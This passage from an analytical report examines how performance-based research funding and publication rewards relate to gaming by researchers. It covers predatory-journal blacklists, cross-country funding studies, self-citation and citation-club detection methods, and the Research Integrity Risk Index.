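*Scientometrics* published the first version of Macháček and Srholec's paper on 7 February 2021. On 6 May, the chief executive editor of Frontiers wrote to demand its immediate retraction, calling Beall's lists biased and unreliable, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers’ demand* (2021). Macháček and Srholec replied that they had acknowledged the lists' limitations and that many earlier studies had used them, including three in *Scientometrics*. The journal's editor sent the paper to new reviewers and retracted it on 6 September.

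The retraction note cited the use of a blacklist without a control group of sound journals, unjustified generalisations about authors from some regions, and the restriction of the analysis to publications in four languages. The last criticism seems to be a misunderstanding, because the four languages were those spoken in the countries being compared, and the study counted articles in any language. A control group might have shown whether authors in these countries also published more in other new or inexpensive journals, but the researchers did not need one to calculate the share of articles in listed journals. The objection to the lists themselves was more serious.

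Ismael Rafols, a member of the journal's editorial board, thought any errors should be corrected instead. Another member, Cassidy Sugimoto, said the evidence suggested that private interests had overridden scientific standards. The publisher's letter started the process, but the editor obtained outside reviews, so the sequence of events alone does not show that commercial pressure decided the outcome.

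*Quantitative Science Studies* published the new version in 2022. The main results survived, but the abstract no longer described Arab, oil-rich and eastern countries as particularly vulnerable. The main pattern had never depended on Frontiers. The first version had also reported results without Frontiers journals, and the differences between middle-income and rich countries were larger in those results. Researchers in rich countries such as Austria and Switzerland were among those who used Frontiers most. Of the 29 Frontiers journals in the study, 25 ranked in the top quarter for citations in at least one field.

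### Disputes over the word "predatory"

Researchers still have no agreed definition of a predatory journal, according to *Predatory Medical Journals in Patent Literature*. Beall published criteria for his lists of suspected predatory journals and publishers but often gave no reasons for listing a particular journal, and listing a publisher implicated every journal it owned. The lists also recorded only a journal's current status, so a study using them could count an article as suspect even if it was properly reviewed before the journal's standards fell.

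The ten journals that Mouton and Valentine set aside after their checks had published 8 per cent of the South African papers that Beall's lists implicated. Most of those papers were in one chemistry journal, which Beall had listed partly because it had no impact factor in 2012. Mouton and Valentine thought there was an innocent explanation for the missing impact factor. Errors on this scale would not change the overall picture for South Africa, but they could be seriously unfair to researchers who had published in the wrongly listed journals.

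Citation rates are not enough to determine which journals are low-quality. Savina and Sterligov used a measure that adjusts citations per paper for differences between fields, and found an average of 0.49 for suspected journals that were still active, against 0.83 for other journals. But a quarter of the suspected journals scored at least 0.68, close to the median of 0.70 for the others. A low score is also weak evidence of poor reviewing, since many legitimate journals cover local subjects on which papers receive few citations.

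Authors may use these journals for reasons that have little to do with targets. *Investigating Country-Specific Perceptions of Predatory Journals and Their Impact on Scholarly Integrity*, a systematic review, reports that researchers in Croatia struggle with the high cost of publishing in reputable journals and know little about open-access alternatives. Others expect established journals to discriminate against them. Authors who write less fluently in English may also find it harder to publish in selective journals. The 2022 study found that English-speaking countries did not have significantly higher shares than French-speaking countries or those that speak other languages. However, Beall listed mainly journals with websites in English, and that bias could have hidden an effect of language.

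A paper in a suspected journal may therefore be an attempt to meet a target with little effort, a mistake, or sound work by someone who could not afford to publish elsewhere. Only the first is gaming, so the national shares probably overstate gaming in the journals they cover. They also leave out papers in weak journals that nobody has listed.

### Removing journals without removing the demand

Elsevier dropped 35 of the suspected journals from Scopus in 2014, 27 in 2015 and 140 in 2016. Papers in journals that it removed over publication concerns fell from nearly 40,000 in 2016 to just over 10,000 in 2017, but the number of papers in suspected journals that were still indexed kept growing. Savina and Sterligov observed that authors quickly moved to other Scopus journals that could be just as dubious but were not on any list. The falls in the table after 2016 may overstate the improvement,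 because Scopus had stopped indexing new papers in the delisted journals and papers in unlisted replacements did not count as suspected. Several dozen of the journals Elsevier had dropped were still active in Web of Science.

Governments have made lists of their own. Malaysia's education ministry compiled a blacklist, and China, which had earlier suspended many poor domestic journals, ordered one in 2018. Finland has gone further by downgrading most journals from two large publishers. The share of Iran's papers in suspect journals fell from 21 per cent in 2011 to 7.5 per cent in 2015, before Elsevier's largest round of removals, so a country can reduce its use of these journals without waiting for Elsevier to remove them from its database. Blacklists still need updating as new journals appear, for as long as authors need papers to meet a requirement.

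More recent cases involve manipulation inside large publishers' journals. In July 2025, Frontiers announced that it would retract 122 articles and linked thousands in other publishers' journals to an "unethical" network (Retraction Watch, *Frontiers to retract 122 articles*, 2025). A commenter on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, pointed out that a reviewer of one 2022 article had co-written an earlier paper with one of its authors. The same reviewer had edited the collection in which the article appeared. The retractions do not show how common such arrangements are or whether national targets encouraged them. But a list of bad journals would not identify this manipulation, because the manipulated articles appear alongside properly reviewed ones.

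## Whether performance-based funding changes behaviour across countries

In all the national cases, the rules changed at the same time as budgets, staffing or the databases, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate. Comparing many countries can help, because a worldwide change, such as a growing database, should also show up in countries that never adopted performance-based funding. The comparisons offer some evidence that rewards lead researchers to write or submit more papers, but their results conflict on whether the research improves.

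### Types of system and the money they move

Later comparisons of performance-based funding systems take their definition from Hicks (2012), *Performance-based university research funding systems*. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, explain that the definition excludes grants for proposed projects and evaluations that only give advice. It also excludes China's cash bonuses, Kazakhstan's degree rules and Italy's habilitation, so comparisons of funding systems leave out some of the clearest cases of researchers responding to rules.

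The systems that qualify assess different things. Panels grade research in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, Norway's formula counted publications, and Sweden's counted citations as well. The share of funding that depends on research performance also differs. Checchi and colleagues cite European Commission figures of 27 per cent in the United Kingdom, 23 in Finland, 17 in Italy, 7 in Norway, 3 in Sweden and 1 in Austria. Such figures depend on the year and on what counts as total funding. A summary of Hicks's article from Georgia Tech, for example, puts the Italian share at 2 per cent of block grants.

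The money may matter less than these percentages suggest. Hicks concluded that the strongest incentives come from competition for prestige, and called the apparent importance of the funding "something of an illusion". This makes systems harder to compare, because prestige is much harder to measure than a share of funding.

The inventory that Rushforth and colleagues compiled for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) classifies national systems along eight dimensions. It covers the systems' design, not their effects, but it helps explain why a single label can mislead. RoRI's *Norway* lists a second national system alongside the publication indicator. In this second system, international panels have evaluated each subject about every ten years since the 1990s, without directly affecting funding. A researcher who classifies Norway only by the publication indicator could attribute the panels'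 effects to it.

### Cash, careers and submissions to *Science*

Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, compared three kinds of reward using the records of the journal *Science*. Authors submitted 110,870 research papers between 2000 and 2009, and the editors accepted 7.3 per cent. The analysis covered 30 countries, of which 11 introduced a new incentive during the decade. China, South Korea and Turkey paid individuals in cash. Germany and Spain linked salaries or promotion to performance. The other six, including Australia, Italy and Norway, linked universities' funding to publications.

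The researchers estimated a model of this form:

log(expected submissions) = effect of the incentive + effect of university research spending + effect of the country + effect of the year

The effect of an incentive is therefore the change after its introduction, compared with changes elsewhere in the same years. They used a similar model for published papers. The last column of the table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

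| Incentive | Countries | Submissions | Published papers | Range for published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 3 | +46% | −2% | −46% to +78% |
| University funding | 6 | +24% | +21% | −6% to +56% |
| Salary or promotion | 2 | +12% | +34% | +11% to +63% |

Cash would increase submissions because it gives authors a reason to try when acceptance is unlikely. The average Chinese bonus in 2008 was $26,212, so even a one-in-fifty chance of acceptance was worth about $520, and a failed attempt took little from the author except time. Editors and reviewers bore much of the burden. Submitting a paper with poor prospects is not gaming in the usual sense, because it raises no indicator unless the editors accept the paper.

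*Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reported that cash had no effect on publication success, and Stephan gave a similar summary in a 2017 interview with the blog. However, the estimate for cash in the table is so imprecise that published papers could have fallen sharply or risen faster than submissions. Under university funding incentives, published papers rose by almost as much as submissions, though chance could explain the increase.

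Acceptance rates are better evidence against cash bonuses. They fell by about a third after the bonuses began, which suggests that many of the extra papers were weaker or a poor fit for the journal. But the fall was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for international collaboration and each country's share of the journal's editorial board.

The favourable result for career incentives depends on only two countries, Germany and Spain, so anything else that helped their scientists publish in *Science* could have produced it. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causality. *Science* also published only about 800 research papers a year. An author trying to add publications with little effort would go to a less selective journal, where these incentives might have different effects.

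### Whether countries publish more

Auranen and Nieminen (2010), in *University research funding and publication performance*, asked whether competition for funding makes papers cheaper to produce. They compared eight countries on two scales: how far core government funding depended on results, and how much research money universities obtained from other sources. They then calculated:

cost per paper = average yearly research spending over six years ÷ average yearly number of papers over the next six years

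Auranen and Nieminen found no straightforward connection between financial incentives and efficiency. The United Kingdom and Australia tied core funding most closely to results and spent relatively little per paper. Denmark also spent relatively little, although it based most of its core funding on existing activity at the time. So did Finland, whose funding system fell between these extremes, while Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden spent more. Even the British and Australian results may make competitive funding look more efficient than it is, because Web of Science covers English-language work best and so records more of what these two countries publish.

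Changes over time suggest a temporary effect. *University Research Performance* (Auranen, 2014), a dissertation that includes the eight-country study, found that short-term improvements could follow greater competition, as in Norway and the United Kingdom. *University Research Evaluation and Funding* (Geuna and Martin, 2003) had similarly concluded from 12 countries that the initial benefits of performance-based funding might exceed its costs, but that the returns seemed to diminish.

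Checchi and colleagues, who all worked at Italy's evaluation agency, ANVUR, tested this on a larger scale by following 31 countries from 1996 to 2016. Eighteen introduced some form of performance-based funding in that period, and the other 13 served as controls. After a system began, the number of Scopus papers from a country rose by about 19 per cent relative to the trend, and the gain then shrank by about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take around 16 years to disappear, much longer than the "few years" in their abstract.

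The 19 per cent figure assumes that publications would otherwise have grown at a steady rate everywhere. The researchers also ran a version that let worldwide growth vary from year to year, which is more realistic because Scopus does not add journals at a constant pace. In that version the estimated increase was about 14 per cent and was not statistically significant. Some increase remains plausible, but the study's evidence for it is weaker than the 19 per cent figure suggests.

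Checchi and colleagues found that peer review increased output more than formulas did, although they had expected the reverse because publications are easy to count. In countries with peer review, the estimated increase averaged 38 per cent in the social sciences and 35 per cent in the humanities, but 13 per cent in the natural sciences. Social scientists and humanities scholars publish more books and more work in national languages than natural scientists do, so some of the increase may have come from moving work to indexed journals.

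### Whether the research improves

Checchi and colleagues measured quality in two ways. The share of a country's papers in the most cited tenth of journals did not change after the reforms. Citation impact rose by about 0.05, on a scale where the world average is 1, but the evidence for this was weak and appeared only in the version of the model that let growth vary by year. The study's evidence for an increase in the number of papers came from a different version.

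The study is also inconsistent about which systems raised citation impact. In its results, the increase is associated with peer review after adjustment for research spending and staff, but its conclusion gives more weight to metrics, which had larger effects in agriculture and medicine. The study grouped Sweden, which paid partly for citations, with Norway, which paid only for publications, as metrics-based systems. It therefore cannot show whether rewarding citations has a different effect from rewarding publications.

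Two of the researchers who had disputed Butler's account of Australia, Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, compared 17 countries by a different measure:

efficiency = percentage increase in highly cited papers ÷ percentage increase in funding

Using changes in spending avoids some of the problems with spending totals, which countries compile differently. ScienceNordic's *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science* reports that differences in funding accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the variation in highly cited output. Countries that distributed more of their money through competition gained less from additional spending, while those whose expert committees regularly evaluated past research gained more. The journal published a correction to the article in 2024, which is a reason not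 to rely heavily on the exact figures.

The competition in this study was for project grants, which Hicks's definition of performance-based funding excludes. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that such funding harms research. The result for retrospective evaluation, which was positive, is more relevant, although some of those evaluations had no link to funding.

The two measures of efficiency rank some countries in opposite orders. The United Kingdom and Finland did well in Auranen and Nieminen's study and the Netherlands did badly, but Sandström and Van den Besselaar found larger gains in the Netherlands. Both findings could be right. Suppose two countries each increase research spending from $10 million to $15 million, and one goes from 100 papers to 120 while the other goes from 50 to 80. The first still pays less per paper ($125,000 against $187,500), but its output has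 grown by only 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the second.

Countries that start from a low level may improve faster whatever their funding rules. Italy and Spain both had low citation impact in 1996, and by 2016 both had overtaken the OECD as a whole. Checchi and colleagues recorded Italy as adopting performance-based funding in 2011 and Spain as never adopting it. Spain's similar rise weakens the argument that evaluation caused Italy's, though Spain had rewarded individual researchers since 1989.

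### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ even on which countries changed their rules, and when.

| Country | Franzoni and colleagues | Checchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | University funding incentive, 2006 | Peer review, 2002 |
| Italy | University funding incentive, 2009 | Peer review, 2011 |
| Norway | University funding incentive, 2006 | Formula, 2003 |
| Spain | Career incentive, 2001 | No system |
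| United Kingdom | No new incentive after 2000 | Peer review, before 1996 |

Publications began to affect university funding in Australia in 1995, but neither study uses that date. Franzoni and colleagues dated the change from the Research Quality Framework, which a new government later cancelled. Checchi and colleagues classed Australia as a peer review system from 2002, although its government was still paying universities by the number of publications. Franzoni and colleagues also dated China's cash incentive to 2001, about a decade after Nanjing University began paying bonuses. Errors like these tend to hide real effects, because they count years with an incentive as years before it.

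Both studies put the United Kingdom in the comparison group because its system began before their data start. Any lasting effect of British assessment is therefore part of the baseline for judging other countries.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Sandström and Van den Besselaar found what they called a fairly strong correlation, −0.58, between universities' managerial autonomy and efficiency. With 17 countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to −0.83, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong. The generally positive review by Shin and colleagues also covered few countries.

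Comparing countries can remove the effect of worldwide trends, but it cannot separate the effects of two reforms that one country introduced together, such as Italy's national research assessment and its habilitation.

Classifying countries by national policy also leaves out incentives within universities. Franzoni and colleagues class Australia and Norway as countries that rewarded institutions, but some universities in both countries passed the incentive on to individual researchers. The effect of a university funding policy is therefore partly the effect of local rewards, which can vary within a country and change without any new national rule.

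### Effects that recur and effects found in one country

The comparative studies mostly measure output and citations, so the national cases provide most of the evidence on particular behaviours.

| Change in behaviour | Where there is evidence |
|---|---|
| More recorded publications | Australia, Norway and the United Kingdom before 1992, but not Denmark |
| Universities applying national rules to individuals | Australia, Norway, Poland and Sweden |
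| Moving work to outlets that count | China, Norway and Sweden |
| Heavy use of suspected low-quality journals | Kazakhstan, Indonesia and some South African universities |
| More submissions to *Science* after cash bonuses | China, South Korea and Turkey, analysed together |
| More self-citation by individual professors | Italy |
| Less-cited papers just before a deadline | United Kingdom |
| Paying more for academics with strong publication records before an assessment | United Kingdom |

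The increase in publications is the most common of these effects but the hardest to classify as gaming, because it has many other possible causes. There is better evidence that universities apply national rules to their own staff, since researchers have documented this directly through surveys and local policies. This also happened under very different national systems, so it is the effect most likely to be a general response to performance-based funding.

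The last three effects in the table each depend on a specific rule. Self-citation helps a candidate only if the evaluation counts it, hurried publication requires a deadline, and hiring researchers for their past papers requires a rule that lets the new employer use those papers. These effects may also seem confined to one country because researchers have not looked for them elsewhere. New Zealand, for example, has also used peer review to allocate funding, so a study of publication dates there could test whether the British deadline effect extends beyond Britain.

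## How policy-induced gaming is detected and attributed

To show that a policy caused gaming, an analyst has to establish that the policy changed what researchers did and that the change added little to the research. Publication records are much better evidence of the first than of the second. For example, they can show that Italian professors cited themselves more after 2012, but not whether those citations were relevant.

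### From an unusual trend to a policy effect

The analyst needs an indicator that the suspected strategy would necessarily change. If researchers in one country form a citation club, they raise the country's inwardness, the share of its citations that come from within the country, even if none of them cites their own papers. But inwardness can also rise for other reasons. Abramo and colleagues point out that it can rise while domestic citations fall. If a country goes from 30 domestic citations out of 100 to 28 out of 80, its inwardness rises from 30 to 35 per cent because citations from abroad have fallen faster.

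A trend in one country also means little without a comparison. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group the policy affected and subtracts the change in a group it did not. Suppose one country introduces a citation threshold for promotion and its neighbour does not. The figures are self-citations as a percentage of all citations.

| | Before | After | Change |
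|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the threshold | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| Neighbour | 22 | 26 | +4 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +5 |

The 5-point difference measures the threshold's effect only if both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can check whether the two moved together in earlier years. In the G10 data that Baccini and colleagues published, Italy's inwardness rose by 4.7 points more than the average for the other ten countries between 2008 and 2016. The same calculation for 2000 to 2008 gives only 0.6 points, so the earlier trends were similar. The result depends more on which countries Italy is compared with. The later difference is 2.8 points against Germany alone and 5.6 against France alone. No choice of comparison country can separate the effect of the habilitation from that of Italy's national research assessment.

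A policy's effect should also begin only once researchers have had time to respond, and it should be largest among those with the most to gain. Abramo and colleagues expect the response to depend too on the effort and expense of gaming, the risk of discovery, the penalty and researchers' ethical standards. A rule that leads to gaming in one country may therefore have little effect in another. If the behaviour reverses when a government withdraws the incentive, that is further evidence that the policy caused it.

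The analyst then has to rule out changes in the database, in collaboration and in the mix of fields. In Abramo and colleagues' data for 2013 to 2017, physicists averaged 3.87 self-citations per paper and industrial engineers 1.07. If physics grew from 20 to 40 per cent of a country's papers, and the rest were all in industrial engineering, the average would rise by about a third, from 1.63 to 2.19, without anyone citing themselves more often. Comparing researchers within the same field solves the problem of a changing field mix, and following a fixed set of journals reduces the effect of a growing database. Collaboration is harder to rule out because it affects which citations count as self-citations.

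### Two definitions of a country self-citation

*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) used two definitions of country self-citation. The broad one, which underlies inwardness, counts any citation where the citing and cited papers both have an author in the same country. The narrow one counts a citation only if the two papers share an author working in the country concerned.

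They illustrated the difference with a small invented network of papers, in which a Dutch researcher and an Italian co-author write a paper that receives five citations. The table shows which of the five citations count as self-citations for the Netherlands.

| Who wrote the citing paper | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers from neither country | No | No |
| The Dutch author | Yes | Yes |
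| The Italian co-author | Yes | No |
| The Italian co-author again | Yes | No |
| A different Italian researcher | Yes | No |

The Dutch self-citation rate for this paper is 80 per cent on the broad definition, although only one of the five citations came from a Dutch researcher. The rate on the narrow definition is 20 per cent. The distortion grows with the number of countries involved. If a paper had authors from every country in the world, every citation to it would be a country self-citation on the broad definition.

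The narrow definition avoids this but misses citation clubs whose members have never written a paper together. Neither definition isolates clubs, so Baccini and Petrovich used both. Some countries' rates depend heavily on the definition. Italy and the United Kingdom had almost the same average rate on the broad definition, 33.1 and 33.0 per cent, but 25.0 and 20.4 per cent on the narrow one. The United States had the largest gap between the two definitions, at 56.1 and 21.7 per cent.

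### Why self-citation rose in one study and fell in the other

The 2019 study found that inwardness rose in all the G10 countries between 2000 and 2016. Baccini and Petrovich found that it fell in most of their 50 countries between 1996 and 2019, even though both studies used Scopus data and the same broad definition. Baccini and Petrovich attribute the discrepancy to the citation window, the period over which a study counts citations to each paper.

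The 2019 study counted all citations up to 2016, so papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had only one. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so they make up more of the total when the window is short. Suppose a country's papers always receive 100 citations in their first two years, 40 of them domestic, and another 400 later, 80 of them domestic. For papers from 2000, inwardness (the domestic share of citations) is 120 out of 500, or 24 per cent. For papers from 2015, which have had only two years, it is 40 per cent. The country appears to have become much more inward even though its citation pattern has not changed.

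Baccini and Petrovich avoided a shrinking window by counting citations only in the year of publication and the following year. A longer fixed window would also have treated every year alike, but it would have lost more of the recent data and hidden sudden changes. For example, if self-citations jump to 80 out of 100 citations in the year of a new policy and return to 40 out of 100 in each of the next two years, a one-year window shows a peak of 80 per cent, a two-year window 60 per cent and a three-year window 53 per cent. Baccini and Petrovich found similar results when they repeated the analysis with one-year and five-year windows. The rise in the earlier study therefore seems to have come from letting the window shrink, rather than from choosing a long or short one.

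The finding about Italy still holds, because the window shrank for every country and comparing Italy with the others removes much of the distortion. With the fixed window, Italy also diverged from the rest of the G10 under both definitions, and by the end of the period it had the group's highest rate under the narrow definition.

The fixed window raises a problem of timing, however. In the 2019 study, later citations to earlier papers helped to explain why the Italian trend changed before the habilitation began. With a two-year window, a citation made in 2013 can affect only the figures for 2012 and 2013, yet Italy began to diverge in 2010. The 2010 figure depends on citations in papers published in 2010 and 2011, so those citations could not have been a response to criteria that appeared in June 2012. Some researchers may have anticipated the reform or responded to the research assessment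 that began in 2011, but part of the divergence probably had another cause. The jump in individual professors' self-citation in 2013 fits the timing of the habilitation better.

### The 50-country comparison

Baccini and Petrovich included every country with at least 100,000 publications in Scopus over the period. They wanted to find countries whose self-citation had followed an unusual course, whatever its level, so they measured the distance between two countries' trends with a formula based on correlation:

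distance = √(2 × (1 − correlation between the two series))

The distance is 0 when two countries' rates move together perfectly, about 1.41 when they are unrelated and 2 when they move in exactly opposite directions. They then plotted the countries so that those with similar trends were close together. Most formed a single cluster in which self-citation rates had declined, probably because total citations grew faster than self-citations. According to a study they cite, the number of papers worldwide grows by 4 per cent a year and the number of references per paper by 1.8 per cent, so the total number of references doubles about every 12 years.

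The formula ignores both the level of a country's self-citation rate and the size of any change in it. A country whose rate falls steadily from 40 to 20 per cent has a distance of 0 from one whose rate falls steadily from 20 to 19. A country far from the cluster therefore had a trend with an unusual shape, but its self-citation rate did not necessarily rise by much.

Twelve countries stood out under both definitions. Baccini and Petrovich examined their research policies and found that all twelve had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations.

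| Country | Policies they identified |
|---|---|
| Colombia | Salary points for research output from 2002; ministry measures citations from 2009 |
| Egypt | Competitive research funding from 2007; university awards for citations |
| Indonesia | Higher education law of 2012; national scoring of researchers from 2017 |
| Iran | National science plan of 2009; papers required for promotion and graduation |
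| Italy | University reform of 2010 |
| Malaysia | Higher education plan of 2007, with performance-based funding |
| Pakistan | Payments based on papers, citations and impact factors from 2002 |
| Romania | Payments for papers from 2007; promotion and funding reform of 2011 |
| Russia | Payments and performance-based funding from 2007; presidential decree of 2012 |
| Saudi Arabia | Development plans from the mid-2000s; pay and promotion tied to papers and citations |
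| Thailand | National research universities chosen partly by ranking and impact factor from 2009 |
| Ukraine | Indexed papers required for professorships from 2015; new science law in 2016 |

Malaysia shows one of the closer matches between a policy and a trend. The only indicator in its 2007 plan for better publications was the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations, and the country's self-citation rose in the following years. Indonesia's national score combined papers, citations and the h-index, and affected grants, promotions and pay. Several of the top scorers had inflated their scores by citing themselves heavily, forming networks to cite one another or publishing many papers in weak journals.

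The argument for the 12 countries as a group is weaker, because Baccini and Petrovich looked for policies after they knew which countries were unusual. Most countries have changed how they reward research since 2002, so such a search is likely to find a policy change. Turkey and South Korea paid researchers cash for papers, as several of the 12 did, yet neither was unusual. A fairer test would classify the policies of all 50 countries before looking at their trends.

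Baccini and Petrovich name Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Sweden as countries that used citations in research evaluation without unusual self-citation. They suggest that the decisive factor is how closely the reward is tied to an individual's pay or career. This agrees with the evidence from Italy, but the examples are not strong, because Bulgaria was not among the 50 countries and most Swedish universities used bibliometric measures to divide their own money, sometimes paying individual authors.

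They also argue that growth in output cannot explain the trends in the 12 countries. In most countries, self-citation fell as output rose, while in the 12 the two were only weakly related or, in Indonesia, rose together. However, output grew fairly steadily in most countries, so this comes close to restating that self-citation did not fall steadily in the 12. It also does not rule out changes in what a country publishes as an explanation. The study combined all fields and included conference papers, and Indonesian researchers moved heavily into conference proceedings during the period. In Russia, other researchers found that country self-citation had risen in proceedings. Some of the trend in these countries could therefore come from the type of publication Scopus was counting.

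China's broad rate rose by 24 percentage points between 1996 and 2018, while its narrow rate fell by 22. Baccini and Petrovich interpret the growing gap as a sign that China's foreign collaborators were citing joint papers more. But only about 18 per cent of China's papers had foreign co-authors, and the gap also includes citations between Chinese researchers who have never worked together. The strong home bias that Qiu and colleagues measured suggests that such citations account for much of the gap.

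Baccini and Petrovich acknowledge that they cannot show that a policy caused an individual author's citation choices, or that all the extra self-citation was opportunistic. They consider the policies the most likely explanation for the overall pattern. That is reasonable for countries such as Italy and Indonesia, where there is separate evidence about individual researchers. For countries such as Thailand, the case depends mainly on an unusual trend and a policy introduced during the same period.

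### Identifying individuals

Gaming through self-citation is easier to detect in the citations a researcher receives than in their reference lists. Suppose an author writes two papers with 50 references each, five of them to the author's own work. Only 10 per cent of the references are self-citations, which would not look unusual. But if the author's papers receive just two citations from anyone else, self-citations make up 10 of the 12 they receive, or 83 per cent. The second rate is harder to keep low because authors choose whom they cite but cannot control who cites them.

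A high self-citation rate can have innocent causes, such as narrow specialisation or a long list of earlier papers. Abramo and colleagues cite evidence that men cite their own papers 70 per cent more than women do. A single cut-off would therefore flag some groups more often, whether or not they were gaming.

The definition of self-citation can also make an individual look guilty because of a colleague's behaviour. A published dataset listed the Italian researcher mentioned earlier at 92 per cent, and only eight of the 100,000 leading scientists in it had a higher rate. The researcher received 456 citations in 2017 to papers published that year. The dataset treated co-authors' citations as self-citations, which brought the total to about 420. Abramo and colleagues counted fewer than 114 as the researcher's own, so co-authors had supplied more than 300. One prolific colleague, whose own self-citation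 rate was over 56 per cent, had co-written 97 per cent of the researcher's papers. The team that compiled the dataset had warned against using a threshold to separate honest researchers from unethical ones.

### Citation networks among universities

A citation club may leave each member's self-citation rate unchanged, so analysts look for groups that cite one another unusually often. Meho (2025), in *Gaming the Metrics*, looked for suspiciously fast growth in output among the 1,000 universities that published most. Between 2018–19 and 2023–24, 98 of them had increased their output by more than 140 per cent, five times the global increase. From these, Meho selected the universities where the share of papers with a first or corresponding author from the university had also fallen sharply. These authors usually lead the research, so the fall suggested that much of the growth came from work led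 elsewhere. Meho added two universities using a second database, for a total of 18: nine in Saudi Arabia, seven in India and one each in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates.

The 18 universities increased their number of papers among the world's most cited 2 per cent from 706 to 7,683, about three times as fast as their total output grew. Meho then identified the institutions that supplied at least 1 per cent of the citations to each university's highly cited papers. The universities averaged 17 such institutions, more than half of which belonged to the same group of 18. Leading universities in the same countries, used as a comparison, averaged 14 such institutions, including Harvard and Tokyo, and 93 per cent of these institutions ranked among the world's top 200.

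This method helps find groups that deserve a closer look, but it has the same weakness as the broad definition of a country self-citation. The 18 universities had also begun to publish many papers together. Of the 425 prolific authors who first published from one of them in 2023, 37 per cent listed affiliations with at least two of the 18. When such an author cites their own paper, it can look like a citation from one university to another. An analyst could check for this by removing citations between papers that share an author. If the dense network remained, a citation club would be a more likely explanation.

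The selection also depended on the database. Meho used Elsevier's SciVal to choose most of the universities, requiring first authorship to have fallen by more than 35 per cent. The study also reports figures from Clarivate's InCites, in which five of the 18 universities do not meet that threshold, and the share of first-authored papers at Najran University rose slightly.

A few universities can also distort a national trend. Lebanon's output doubled over the period, but without the Lebanese American University it rose by only 17 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the national total might have searched for a government policy to explain growth that came mostly from one university.

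### The Research Integrity Risk Index

Meho also proposed a score, the Research Integrity Risk Index or RI², which combines retractions with papers in journals that Scopus or Web of Science has removed over their standards. In its original form:

RI² = ½ × (retraction rate ÷ highest retraction rate + delisted share ÷ highest delisted share)

The highest values, taken from the 1,000 universities that publish most, were 26.82 retractions per 1,000 papers and 15.35 per cent of papers in delisted journals in the June 2025 edition. A university with 5 retractions per 1,000 papers and 3 per cent of its papers in delisted journals would score 0.19, which is in the "High Risk" tier (0.174 to 0.252). The tier above, "Red Flag", contains the top 5 per cent, so the index would always put about 50 of the 1,000 universities there, however common misconduct was.

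The index placed 17 of the 18 universities in the top tier and none of the eight comparison universities in the top three tiers. This is only a partial test, because Meho designed the index after finding high retraction rates and heavy use of delisted journals at those 18. Meho also works at the American University of Beirut, one of the comparison universities, and its neighbour, the Lebanese American University, was among the most extreme cases. That is a good reason for others to repeat the analysis.

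Iqhrammullah, Rampengan and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed Metrics, Damaging Outcomes*, object to giving retractions and delisted journals equal weight, since a database may remove a journal for editorial problems unrelated to a particular paper. A university with no retractions but 8 per cent of its papers in delisted journals would score 0.26, enough for a red flag. If retractions made up 70 per cent of the score, as they suggest, it would score 0.16. They also argue that Indonesian researchers often publish in inexpensive local journals because they cannot afford the fees elsewhere, and that databases sometimes remove journals without a clear explanation.

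Critics of the index point out that several universities with red flags rank near the top in Indonesia for research performance. This is a weak defence, because gaming would raise a university in such a ranking. Their objection to counting retractions is stronger, because careful journals investigate more complaints and so may retract more papers. Penalising universities for retractions gives them a reason to avoid these journals. IREG Observatory notes that the count includes papers withdrawn for honest error or editorial failure as well as misconduct.

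The index also does not adjust for a university's mix of fields. Worldwide, journals had retracted 9.3 of every 1,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and 2023, compared with 0.2 in the arts and humanities. A university that published only mathematics and matched the subject's world average retraction rate would score 0.173 from retractions alone, just below the "High Risk" tier.

Co-authors can affect a university's score, just as they can affect an individual's self-citation rate. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that the federal universities of Goiás and Uberlândia appeared in the ranking because their researchers had co-written papers, later retracted, with someone at a smaller institution. The index left out that institution because it published too little. Uberlândia's research director disputed the number of retractions attributed to the university.

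Meho describes the original study as "diagnostic, not causal" and says that anomalies are not proof of misconduct. Leiden Madtrics' *When Impact Signals Become Noisy* likewise presents the index as an early warning. But "Red Flag" is easy to read as an accusation, and Iqhrammullah and colleagues complain that Indonesian newspapers repeated the label without questioning the method.

By October 2025 the index also included self-citation. In *From Risk to Resilience*, Meho (2025) announced a fourth component that would count retractions by first and corresponding author. This would help separate universities that led retracted work from those whose staff played a minor part, although the existing retraction rate would still count both. SCImago, which publishes university rankings, has since launched a platform with nine indicators of institutional risk.

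## What happened when governments stopped paying for publications

If paying for papers led researchers to write more papers or weaker ones, ending the payments should at least partly reverse the change. Australia removed publications from its university funding formula in 2017, China banned cash bonuses for papers in 2020, Denmark closed its publication indicator in 2021, and Norway stopped paying universities for publication points in 2025. No clear reversal has appeared in any of the four countries, though researchers have measured little outside China. The absence of a reversal is hard to interpret because promotion rules or habit may sustain behaviour that the payments started.

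### China's order of February 2020

Chinese leaders had objected for years to the reliance on international papers. Xi Jinping asked scientists in 2016 to publish at home, and in 2018 five national bodies told universities not to overuse papers, titles and awards in evaluation. Shu and colleagues found no significant change until the pandemic. In early 2020 Chinese researchers published findings on the new coronavirus in two leading Western medical journals instead of Chinese ones, and the public accused them of delaying the response.

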